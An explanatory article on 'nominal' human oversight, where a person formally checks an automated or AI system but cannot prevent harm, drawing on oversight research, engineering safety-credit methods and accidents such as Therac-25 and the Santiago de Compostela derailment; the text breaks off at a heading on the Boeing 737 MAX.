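# The nominal human in the loop: human oversight used in place of safety design

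## What a nominal human in the loop is

A human in the loop is a person who must act before an automated system's output takes effect, such as the doctor who signs a prescription that software has drafted. People also use the phrase more loosely for anyone who watches a machine and could step in. Companies and public bodies often point to such a person as the reason a system is safe. The person is nominal when they formally hold the role but could not prevent the system from causing harm.

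Suppose a water company installs a program that sets the chlorine dose for a town. An employee sits at a screen with the instruction to "supervise the system and step in if something goes wrong". Nobody has told her what a failed sensor looks like on the screen, or how many minutes overdosed water would take to reach the first home. She also doesn't know whether the stop button closes the valve or only freezes the program with the valve open. The company's safety file lists her job title as the safeguard against dosing errors.

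Real instructions can be nearly as thin. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check exam answers that a language model had graded. Each participant got a sample solution and had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. They had to find their own method, and often went through every answer in turn, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards, they said one of their main needs was a clear description of their role and tasks. Axios (2025), in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, noted that technology leaders promise the public that humans will stay in the loop, but that it remains unclear who those humans are and where they fit.

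The water company skipped what engineers call a hazard analysis, a systematic list of the ways a system can go wrong, how bad and how frequent each would be, and what prevents it. Each way of going wrong is a failure mode. For example, the sensor might read low and the program might add chlorine to compensate. A failure mode is unspecified if the designers left undefined how it would be detected, what the response would be, or which part would be responsible. Unspecified failure modes include those nobody thought of and those somebody thought of but left to "the operator".

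The safety architecture is the parts of the design that prevent a failure or limit its harm. At the waterworks, it might include a second sensor, a valve that shuts when the two sensors disagree, and a hard limit on the dose, which the employee cannot dismiss as she could a warning. If the town can live off its reservoir for a day, the shut valve is a safe state, a condition that the system can enter by itself and in which it no longer threatens harm. The danger that remains despite these measures is the residual risk.

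### In, on and over the loop

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose replacing the picture of a loop with the causal question of whether the system would produce its output if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop, and Baum and Laux call this contribution constitutive and compare it to a gate. If the system would go ahead anyway, but the person could prevent, change or override the output, the person is on the loop. Baum and Laux call this role corrective and compare it to a switch. An established scale of automation levels places a computer that acts once a human approves next to one that gives the human a limited time to veto, but Baum and Laux hold that the person's role changes in kind between these two steps.

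When the person is asleep, absent or too busy to respond, a gate blocks every action, whereas a veto window lets every action proceed once it closes. But a gate stops nothing if the person clicks "approve" every time. Baum and Laux therefore deny that such a person oversees anything, even if the action cannot proceed without their click.

A person over the loop sets the limits in advance and does not watch individual decisions. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory oversight if the person can later inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. Otherwise, it is ordinary design. One car can combine all these roles. The driver must confirm each lane change (in the loop) and can override the route the car picked (on the loop). Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand (over the loop).

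Some people on the loop see the output only after it has taken effect. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who reviewed logs of chats between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. The tutors could influence later answers but not those a student had already read, and they remained unsure whether their interventions mattered.

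Baum and Laux reason that an overseer who never intervenes makes no causal difference to any particular output, but still changes something, because the overseer would have corrected a defective one. This holds only if the overseer would have noticed the defect and stopped it. A year without interventions doesn't show whether the overseer was capable or nominal.

### How much the person can change

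In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) analyse the same arrangements using computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can compute. They start from the oracle machine, a program that at certain points sends a question to an outside source, the oracle, and continues with the answer. How the oracle reaches its answer does not matter to the theory. In their model, the human is the oracle. If $T$ is the program and $f$ is the function that gives the person's answers, together they compute a result $T^f$, and one can examine how far that result depends on $f$.

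A question to the person counts as a real query only if the answer changes which outputs the program can still reach. This excludes questions whose answers the program ignores and questions that lead to the same output whatever the answer. The power to halt the program does not count either. Chiodo and colleagues then classify arrangements by their real queries, using a driver and a route planner as the example.

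| Arrangement | Real queries | With a route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The driver sees one route and takes it or leaves it |
| Endpoint action | One, and its answer is the output | The driver picks one of several routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly with no fixed limit | The driver answers a series of questions, each depending on earlier answers, and may end up with advice to take the train |

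In trivial monitoring, the program computes the same function whoever monitors it, and the person can only stop it early. Many approval steps are of this type, with a person who must approve the output but has almost no influence on its content. The two classifications treat these steps differently. Baum and Laux consider a person whose sign-off is mandatory to be in the loop, since no output takes effect without it. Chiodo and colleagues count a bare accept-or-reject choice as trivial monitoring and place it on the loop.

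A human with little influence over a system can still be useful. Chiodo and colleagues call the power to stop a crucial safety role, and a worker who can halt a press before it closes on a hand needs no other power. But stopping has to be safe, which it usually is for a press and is not for an aircraft in flight. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because every real query lets a human see an intermediate step of the computation. They argue this from the structure of the interaction, without experimental evidence, and they list fatigue among the ways it can fail.

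The formalism also includes little about the person. Twenty yes-or-no questions can be equivalent, in theory, to one choice from a list of $2^{20}$ options, but nobody can read a list of a million routes. A driver who takes the top route without looking performs the same kind of endpoint action as one who compares all the routes.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met.

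The overseer needs *causal power*, the ability to make a change that averts the harm. An overseer lacks this power if they can only watch, or if they have only "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or an objection that nobody will consider. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes how the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

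*Epistemic access* means knowing enough to recognise the risk and to choose an action that reduces it. The knowledge need not be perfect. The EDPS reports that judges and police officers in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret scores from a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner.

*Self-control* is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. An overseer can lose it through exhaustion or because the job is monotonous. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Finally, the overseer must have *fitting intentions*, which means wanting to reduce the risk. A personnel manager who has to check a hiring program for unfairness, but also has to invite only the best-looking candidates, has a reason to leave some unfairness uncorrected.

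On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for preventing the harm. Someone who does not meet all three is not responsible for preventing it, even if doing so is part of their job description.

A nominal overseer is a person who formally holds the oversight role but does not meet at least one of the four conditions, and so lacks the information, time, ability, power or motive to prevent the harm. Time is not a separate condition because a shortage of it undermines the others. A few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and an override that is available for a split second gives no real power. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an "illusion of human control" where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

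Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given setting requires. Effectiveness also varies with the type of failure. The employee at the waterworks would probably catch a dose reading of zero, but she could not catch a sensor that drifts a little every day unless someone gave her a second measurement to compare. Her oversight is effective for the first failure and nominal for the second, so an engineer learns very little from being told only that "a human oversees the system."

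### What nominal oversight is not

Oversight of a known residual risk can look like nominal oversight. Suppose the company's engineers know that the sensor drifts. They have the employee test a water sample by hand each morning and shut the valve if her result differs from the sensor's by more than a stated amount. She now has a defined sign to look for, a deadline and a way to act, and the engineers can test whether the procedure works. Gaube and colleagues, who wrote partly in response to the human-oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, describe effective oversight along these lines, as one layer in a larger system of risk management.

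A system with no overseer, called "human off the loop", is different because its designers can't cite a human as a safeguard and have to argue that the machine itself is safe. It may still be more dangerous than a system with a weak overseer, who will catch something now and then.

People may also be included in a decision for reasons unrelated to safety. The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine roles in *Humans in the Loop*. Two bear directly on preventing harm: correcting the system's mistakes, and providing resilience by acting as a backup or stopping everything in an emergency. In other roles, a human gives reasons that make a decision legitimate, protects the dignity of the person affected, takes the liability, slows the process down or keeps a job. A regulator may want some of these even if they make decisions less accurate.

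A judge who hears a defendant before confirming a computed risk score may do something valuable even if the judge never corrects a score. But if someone also counts the hearing as the check on the computation, that judge is a nominal overseer. Crootof and colleagues observe that policymakers rarely say which role they want the human to play, and unless they do, nobody can assess whether the human is succeeding.

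### The argument for relying on a person

The reasoning behind the water company's safety file seldom appears in full. Written out, it has five premises:

1. The machine will fail in ways that nobody foresaw.
2. A person can handle what nobody foresaw.
3. The person will notice the failure.
4. The person will judge it independently of the machine.
5. The person will have the time and the means to act.

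Therefore the system is safe enough.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that it holds for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks without instructions for each step. Because developers build agents to be flexible, nobody can list in advance all their possible sequences of actions and failures.

Premise 2 is true often enough to be attractive. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that calculates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can receive blood. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can correct the estimate. The doctor can do this because she has information that the program lacks, which will not always be the case.

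The other premises concern a particular person in a particular workplace. For premise 3, Gaube and colleagues break noticing into steps. A sign of the failure has to reach the overseer, who must then pick it out and interpret it correctly. People also tend to get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

Baum and Laux propose testing premise 4 by asking whether the person could have formed the same judgement without the system. They describe an intensive-care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger developed through long work with a warning system. Even when overriding an alert, this clinician partly thinks in the system's terms. People who have independent evidence may still follow the machine when it contradicts that evidence, which is known as automation bias. Premise 5 requires a control that works and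 enough time to use it.

The argument depends on every premise, because a failure gets through if any one step breaks. In an invented example, a person notices nine in ten dangerous failures, judges nine in ten of those correctly, knows what to do about nine in ten of the ones judged correctly, and can act in time on nine in ten of those. The catch rate, the share of dangerous outputs that the overseer stops, is then $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, so about a third get through even though the person is good at every step. If the machine fails dangerously three times a year, about one harmful event a year results, and whether this is "safe enough" depends on how bad the event is. Engineers call the risk reduction that an analysis attributes to a person or a device its safety credit. Accepting the five premises means giving the person generous safety credit without any figures to support it.

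Premise 1 also undermines the premises after it. The possibility of unforeseen failures makes a person seem necessary, but if nobody foresaw a failure, then nobody chose the reading that would reveal it, set an alarm for it, worked out how long the employee would have to respond, or trained her for it. She would lack most of what she needs, though she may still prevent the harm, perhaps because she notices that the tap water smells wrong.

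The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related difficulty in a 1983 passage that the EDPS quotes. A company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That description is too strong for failures with an obvious sign, such as the zero reading, but it fits failures that only a better calculation would expose.

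The EDPS adds that organisations that expect people to catch the defects may put off thorough testing. Some failures will then go unforeseen because nobody looked for them, when a hazard analysis could have let engineers deal with them as ordinary engineering problems before anyone had to monitor the system.

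## How much safety a human operator can be credited with

Chemical engineers put a figure on the operator in a procedure called layer of protection analysis. They pick one initiating event, such as the failure of a controller, and estimate how often it happens. They then list the layers that stand between this event and the accident, and estimate how likely each layer is to fail when the plant needs it. If the layers are independent of each other, the frequencies and probabilities multiply:

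$$f_{\text{accident}} = f_{\text{event}} \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

The engineers compare the result with the accident frequency they will tolerate. A layer that fails on one demand in ten ($p = 0.1$) makes the accident ten times rarer, so its safety credit is 10.

An operator who responds to an alarm can be one of the layers, normally with a credit of at most 10. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009), which is official British guidance, sets this limit for ordinary alarms. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) likewise assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. It considers one time in a hundred the best achievable, and only where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps reviewing them.

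HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* explains that a company may claim more than a tenfold reduction in risk only if the alarm and the operator together meet the standard for safety instrumented systems, which involves a specialist estimate of the human errors at each step of the response. The equipment also limits the claim. In the example calculations of *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, the hardware alone fails on 4.5% of demands if it belongs to the ordinary control system and on 2.4% if it has a safety rating, so even a perfect operator could not achieve a hundredfold reduction with either.

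### A worked example

Suppose the water company's dosing controller fails dangerously once every 10 years, and the company will tolerate one serious overdose every 100,000 years. The company must then prevent all but one in 10,000 of those failures from causing a serious overdose. The failure rates of the two engineered layers below are invented.

| Layer added | Fails on | Serious overdose once every |
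|---|---|---|
| None | | 10 years |
| Employee responds to an alarm | 1 demand in 10 | 100 years |
| Automatic shut-off with its own sensor and valve | 1 demand in 100 | 10,000 years |
| Mechanical limit on the dosing pump | 1 demand in 10 | 100,000 years |

The employee reduces the risk by a factor of 10, and the engineered layers must reduce it by a further factor of 1,000. If the company has overestimated her and she fails every time, an overdose will happen once every 10,000 years, which is ten times too often but still rare.

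The safety file in the first section listed the operator's job title and no engineered layers. To reach the same target alone, she could fail no more than once in 10,000 alarms, a rate a hundred times lower than HSE's best figure. She would also get very little practice, because a real alarm would come only once a decade.

### What the operator needs to earn the credit

The Leadership Group treats an alarm as a chain made up of a sensor, a light or sounder, the operator, and the valve or other device the operator uses. All four must be separate from the parts whose failure started the problem and from the parts that other protection layers use. The operator then has to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out before the process passes the point of no return.

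An operator's response can be credited only if an operator is always present, the alarm has high priority and clearly indicates the hazard, and the operator has practised a response set out in the operating instructions. The Leadership Group advises caution about claiming any credit if the operator might need to ask a supervisor first. It also wants analysts to consider how long the response would take someone who is new to the job or has never seen the alarm, which may be true even of experienced staff on a well-run site.

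The time allowed for an operator to respond affects where a tank's alarm must be set. In one of the Leadership Group's examples, petrol flows into a 20-metre tank at up to 1,200 cubic metres per hour, and the operator has five minutes from the alarm to stop the flow completely. In that time, 100 cubic metres flow in and the level rises by 20 centimetres, so the alarm must sound at least 20 centimetres below the level that trips the automatic cut-off. The cut-off takes two minutes to stop the flow, so it trips 8 centimetres below the top of the tank. Working out where to set the alarm therefore requires both the flow rate and the time needed to close the valve.

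### Why a second person adds little

The failure probabilities of two employees can be multiplied ($0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$) only if their failures are independent. If a second employee watches the same display as the first, both depend on the same sensor, so their failures are not independent.

The hardware figure of 4.5% shows how much this matters. For the whole alarm layer to fail on 10% of demands, the operator can mishandle about 5.8% of the alarms that work. Now add an equally good colleague whose mistakes have nothing to do with the first operator's. The layer fails if the hardware fails or if both people do:

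$$0.045 + 0.955 \times 0.058^2 \approx 0.048$$

The credit rises from 10 to about 21, whereas independent layers would have given 100. The credit would stay below $1/0.045 \approx 22$ however many more colleagues were added.

Real colleagues do worse, because their mistakes are related. The Leadership Group notes that people may be reluctant to check each other, or may assume that an experienced colleague got it right. The first person may also take less care if they know that someone will check. The group therefore advises analysts to ask, for each type of error, what would alert the checker that did not alert the first person. If a worker forgets to open a valve, perhaps nobody calls the checker. If the worker opens the wrong valve and shows that valve to the checker, the checker will confirm that it is open. If both work from the same incorrect information, the check has no benefit.

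The guidance followed a fire at the Buncefield oil depot north of London. On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank at the depot was filling with petrol. The Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield* describes the tank's two forms of level control: a gauge that employees used to monitor the filling, and an independent switch meant to shut the operation down if the level got too high. The gauge stuck and the switch did not work, so the tank overflowed and the vapour exploded the next morning. A second employee at the screen would have seen the same stuck reading. The investigators called for independent, automatic overfill protection that does not need anyone to respond to an alarm, according to Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield*.

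A second person with different information can earn credit. For example, a third party who verifies a manual measurement of the tank's level before a transfer can be credited if the procedure formally requires the check and someone records it. Informal checks earn no credit, though they may help. In a presentation by its laboratory (HSL, 2016), HSE described other arrangements for which it would not accept a claim, including an operator who relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and one who has other demands on their time.

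### How carmakers count on the driver

The car industry credits drivers hazard by hazard rather than by a fixed amount. Under ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be (S), how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous (E), and how well the people involved could avoid the harm (C, for controllability). The three ratings determine the integrity level, which sets how rigorously the manufacturer must design and test the system. The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. Below A is "QM", where ordinary quality management is enough.

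The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reproduces the standard's table in a study of systems that keep a car centred in its lane. For the worst injuries (S3), the levels are:

| How often the situation occurs | C1: simply controllable | C2: normally controllable | C3: difficult to control or uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: very low probability | QM | QM | A |
| E2: low probability | QM | A | B |
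| E3: medium probability | A | B | C |
| E4: high probability | B | C | D |

In the bottom row, changing the rating from C3 to C1 lowers the requirement from D to B, although the car, the road and the possible injuries stay the same. In the second row, the same change means a potentially fatal failure needs no integrity level.

NHTSA's analysts applied the table to a system that steers too little and lets the car leave its lane. They assigned level B if the car's design keeps the driver engaged, and level D if the driver may have stopped paying attention. They considered the second case because several reports described drivers misusing such systems despite warnings in the owner's manual. They cited one study in which disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and others suggesting that drivers need around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. At 120 km/h,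 a car travels 23 metres in 0.7 seconds and more than 330 metres in 10 seconds. For a system that steers too much and drives the car out of its lane, the analysts required level D even with an engaged driver.

The controllability rating is therefore a prediction about people, and engineers often make it before there is a finished warning or control to test on drivers. Boeing relied on a similar prediction about pilots in the 737 MAX. ISO 26262 offers some protection because it assigns each hazard the strictest level found in any driving situation. But if the analyst is too optimistic about drivers in every situation, the manufacturer will build a less reliable system and depend more on the driver.

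### The first 30 minutes at a nuclear plant

Nuclear regulators normally want designers to give the operator no credit at the start of an emergency. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects that no human intervention should be necessary for about 30 minutes. ONR counts the time from when the plant indicates to the operator that a safety system is needed, whereas the association of Western European regulators counts it from the initiating event. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as a possible minimum for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

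Suppose analysts estimate that operators need 12 minutes to detect a fault, diagnose it and plan a response, and another 10 to carry it out. In the safety case, the analysts still can't assume that the action starts before minute 30, so it ends at minute 40. If the safety system has to be running by minute 35 to make the plant safe, the designers have to automate the action or give the plant more time, for example with a larger supply of cooling water. If the operators need 45 minutes to diagnose the fault, the analysts have to assume that the action starts at minute 45.

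ONR's reason is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are stressed and face many alarms without yet knowing what is going on. Operators can also make things worse. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the panel showed only that the valve's electric power had gone off, but the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. They cut back the pumps that were replacing the lost water. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, so half an hour would not have protected the plant from a misleading display.

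ONR treats the 30-minute figure as a design principle that makes engineers provide large enough safety systems. ONR states that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, and that such an analysis would give a different answer for each event and plant.

American regulators tried to find a time criterion of their own and gave up. In 1978, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened the issue described in its file *Item B-17* because existing plants relied on operators in some emergencies. At some plants, for example, operators had to manually switch the emergency cooling to another water source before a tank ran empty. When NRC staff assessed the issue in 1982, they assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, compared with once in 10,000 for automatic controls. By these figures, automation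 makes failure 100 times less likely early on but only 10 times less likely later. The staff called the uncertainties "very large".

The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) had meanwhile set minimum response times. In 1995, NRC staff proposed to settle the issue by endorsing a newer edition of the standard. The commission's advisory committee on reactor safety objected because the standard's technical basis was not available for review, as the committee recalls in *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without any new requirement, pointing to better training, simulators and emergency procedures. Three years earlier, its *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) had alerted plants to the crediting of operator actions in place of automatic ones.

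A round number is useful here even with no data behind it. Without it, a designer who wants to save the cost of an automatic system could argue that operators need only eight minutes, and there are few real accidents to check that claim against. ONR allows exceptions for existing plants and simple tasks if the company can justify them. For example, a crane driver may get credit for responding sooner, because the driver is already controlling the load, the signal is clear and the right action is always to stop.

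### Credit for unspecified failures

An unspecified failure mode, such as unforeseen sensor drift, has no alarm, practised response or time allowance, so it meets none of these conditions. The Leadership Group advises analysts to claim no risk reduction for an incomplete alarm layer. In the formula, the employee's probability of failure becomes $p = 1$, and the whole 10,000-fold reduction has to come from elsewhere. ONR's method gives the same result because it requires a deadline and an estimate of the time needed to meet it. Similarly, a carmaker can't rate a driver's control over a situation its engineers have not identified.

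This is a rule for the calculation, not a prediction that the employee will fail. The analyst has no basis for saying whether the employee would catch the failure nine times in ten or one time in fifty.

Engineers can reduce the number of such failures without foreseeing every cause. A chlorine meter at the outlet of the waterworks, with an alarm and a practised response, covers any fault that raises the chlorine level there, including faults nobody foresaw. Nuclear plants use the same idea in symptom-based emergency procedures, which operators can follow without working out what broke. The NRC listed these procedures among its reasons for closing its issue. Such procedures make it possible to credit an operator with handling a failure whose cause was unforeseen, provided that someone foresaw the symptom and chose an instrument to measure it.

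### Real rescues

People sometimes prevent disasters that no procedure covered. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre when early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the warning. A fully automatic chain from satellite to response would have lacked his judgement about what an attack would look like.

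Pilots provide less dramatic but more plentiful evidence. In safety audits of ordinary airline flights, trained observers in the cockpit see crews deal with equipment malfunctions on a sizeable minority of flights, nearly all of which land safely. Accident statistics leave out these successes, so they show many human errors and few rescues. Process engineers also value operators' ability to recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown, which can itself be hazardous.

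To turn such evidence into safety credit, an analyst also needs to know how often people failed in comparable situations. Petrov's decision was one success in one trial, and he became famous because he was right. He would have had to judge 29 similar alarms correctly in a row to show with 95% confidence that he was right at least nine times in ten, since $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$. Petrov later said he had never been sure. Another officer on the same shift might have passed the warning on, and nobody can say how likely that was.

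Petrov also had circumstances that helped him. He had other evidence to compare with the satellite reports, and he could prevent the immediate harm by declining to confirm them. An employee who has to find and close the right valve within five minutes has a different task, so Petrov's success is very little evidence that she would succeed.

The pilots' record is a better basis for a number because there are so many flights. But many of the malfunctions that crews handled were minor, so they can't all be counted as accidents prevented. For many of the serious ones, manufacturers and airlines have provided a warning, a checklist and simulator training, so the pilots meet the conditions under which process engineers would also give an operator credit. The record supports credit for failures of that kind, but much less so for failures where the warning is missing or the checklist does not fit.

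Under ONR's rules, the safety case counts no help from operators during the first 30 minutes, so the plant has to be safe enough even if they do nothing. Operators may still start a safety system before it starts automatically, or step in if it fails to work, but the design should prevent them from switching off one that is responding correctly.

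## Operators as the only barrier in Therac-25, at Santiago de Compostela and in the Boeing 737 MAX

The argument for relying on a person assumes that people can handle what nobody foresaw. The accidents involving the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, the train at Santiago de Compostela and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner test that assumption. In each case, the designers had left it to the operator to stop a failure that could kill people.

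The designers in the three cases foresaw the danger to different degrees. The makers of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine did not foresee the programming errors that injured its patients. Boeing foresaw that a control function in the 737 MAX might push the nose down by mistake, but did not test what else the pilots would see and hear when it did. At Santiago de Compostela, engineers had written down the danger and made the driver responsible for it.

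### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because a metal target had to turn the electrons into X-rays and a filter then absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the beam ran at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a massive overdose. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six overdoses at American and Canadian clinics between June 1985 and January 1987. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed only eleven machines.

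On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She noticed, moved the cursor up, changed the letter and pressed return until the cursor was back at the bottom of the screen. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and because of a programming error it checked for changes only at the start of that period. She finished within the eight seconds, so one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another left the beam at its X-ray settings.

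The previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and circuits that monitored the beam independently of the computer. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software. In its 1983 safety analysis, the company's engineers excluded any remaining software errors by assumption. They put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at $10^{-11}$, without giving a reason.

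The Therac-20 had the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, its fuses and breakers sometimes tripped three times a week when a new class started. The physicist Frank Borger traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The students were less skilled than the operator in Tyler, but nobody was hurt because the protective circuits kept the beam off each time.

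In Tyler, the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a "treatment pause", which indicated a low-priority problem. A sheet on the machine described the code as a "dose input 2" error, and the manuals did not explain it. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was either too high or too low. The dose appeared to be too low because the display showed only 6 of 202 units delivered, probably because the radiation had exceeded what the detectors could measure.

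The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause. At another clinic, a Therac-25 reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her instructors had described "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. On the day of the Tyler accident, the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator could neither see nor hear the patient.

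The doctor had prescribed 180 rads, the unit of absorbed dose then in use. Later simulations indicated that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, too fast for any operator to stop. But the second exposure came only when the operator pressed "P", as the patient was getting up to find help. He died five months later. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the previous summer, an operator had restarted the treatment four times while the display read "no dose". These operators could have prevented the repeat exposures, but they saw nothing on the screen that gave them a reason to.

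Three weeks after the first accident in Tyler, the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake, and the machine fatally overdosed another patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineers could reproduce it only after Hager told them to type faster. People did work out a failure that nobody had foreseen, but only through repeated trials with no patient on the table.

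AECL had at first made only small changes. After the Hamilton overdose, it told clinics to check the turntable by eye until further notice. It then modified the turntable's position switches and claimed that this had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, although it had not established the cause of the overdose. Canada's radiation regulator asked for dose-rate malfunctions to end the treatment, but AECL only cut the number of restarts allowed from five to three. After the second accident in Tyler, AECL wrote to clinics telling them to remove the cap of the cursor key and tape over the switch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger.

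AECL revised its correction plan four times before the FDA approved it in June 1987, subject to final testing and a safety analysis. The final plan, a fifth revision in July, had more than 20 changes, and the redesign included hardware safeguards against software errors. In the first version of the plan, AECL had already proposed a circuit that would shut off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software was doing.

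In January 1987, before clinics had received the changes planned after Tyler, a different programming error gave a patient in Yakima, Washington, an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. According to AECL's quality assurance manager, the changes would have prevented this accident too. Like the chlorine meter at the waterworks' outlet, a circuit that measures the beam can catch faults that nobody has thought of.

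### The curve at Santiago de Compostela

On the evening of 24 July 2013, a train from Madrid approached Santiago de Compostela at almost 200 km/h, the highest speed allowed for it on that line. It derailed at 179 km/h on a curve with a limit of 80 km/h. Spain's railway accident investigation commission (CIAF) counted 80 deaths and found that the signals, track and brakes had all worked properly (*Final Report on Serious Railway Accident No 0054/2013*, 2014).

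The line had a European train control system, ERTMS, which can supervise a train's speed and brake it automatically. Towards Santiago, ERTMS ended about 4 kilometres before the curve. From there, trains had only ASFA, an older Spanish system that relays information from trackside beacons. ASFA could react to some kinds of speeding, and had sounded an alert about ten minutes before the accident when the train slightly exceeded 200 km/h. But no beacon transmitted the 80 km/h limit, because the rules did not require beacons at permanent speed limits.

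The railway had originally planned to extend ERTMS to Santiago station, but shortened the coverage after changing the track layout. Trains of this class had also been running with ERTMS switched off since June 2012 because it was unreliable on them. CIAF considered neither decision a direct cause. Reversing only one of them would indeed have left the train without ERTMS at the curve, but together they removed the system that could have braked it.

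Engineers recorded this dependence in the safety case for the signalling. They noted that trains running under ASFA had to comply with the line's table of maximum speeds, and marked this as a "risk exported to the driver". An independent assessor repeated the item without saying who the risk had been exported to. CIAF later recommended that new lines get a joint risk assessment covering the track, signals, trains and drivers.

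Every signal the driver passed was green, because a green signal means that the track ahead is clear, even if there is a sharp curve. The sign showing the lower speed limit stood about 45 metres into the curve. The timetable in the cab listed the change, but drivers chose where to start braking. This driver told the court that his cue was a signal about 4 kilometres before the curve.

The driver passed that signal 43 seconds into a phone call from the train manager, who wanted to know which platform track would suit a family getting off at a later station. The call lasted 100 seconds. The driver applied the emergency brake four seconds after it ended, about 220 metres before the curve, and the train derailed seven seconds later.

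By a rough estimate from CIAF's data, the driver could have applied the emergency brake up to about 38 seconds after passing his usual signal and still entered the curve at the 80 km/h limit. His phone call lasted beyond that point. The signal was 3.6 kilometres before the curve, and the train needed about 1.5 kilometres to slow from 200 to 80 km/h. The brake took about three seconds to have an effect and then slowed the train by a little under 1 metre per second each second.

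An experienced driver had assessed the danger of the curve in December 2011, the month the line opened. At least nine people at the train company, Renfe, knew of the assessment. CIAF found no record that anyone had passed it to Renfe's safety management or to Adif, the company that runs the tracks.

The investigators at CIAF had also examined six other derailments on curves since 2008, all caused primarily by speeding, and had mainly recommended that the companies discourage risky behaviour by drivers. CIAF said none of them resembled the Santiago accident. According to Metropolitano's *Angrois la curva habría estado protegida*, the European Railway Agency disagreed because the earlier accidents also involved excessive speed, a curve and no beacons.

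After the Santiago crash, Adif identified 375 places where the speed limit changed significantly. By March 2014, it had installed signs and beacons at the 122 where the drop was largest relative to the lower limit and trains ran fastest. Renfe banned drivers from using mobile phones except in emergencies or when other communication failed.

CIAF nonetheless named the driver's excessive speed as the cause and the phone call as a contributory cause. Global Railway Review reported the European criticism that automatic train protection should have intervened before the driver's error became fatal. Critics also questioned the commission's independence because the safety directors of Adif and Renfe had belonged to the investigating team. CIAF (2016) replied that its own members had confirmed their independence in writing, but did not address the role of the two directors. A Spanish court has since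 convicted both the driver and Adif's former head of operating safety (Railvolution, *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment*, 2024).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

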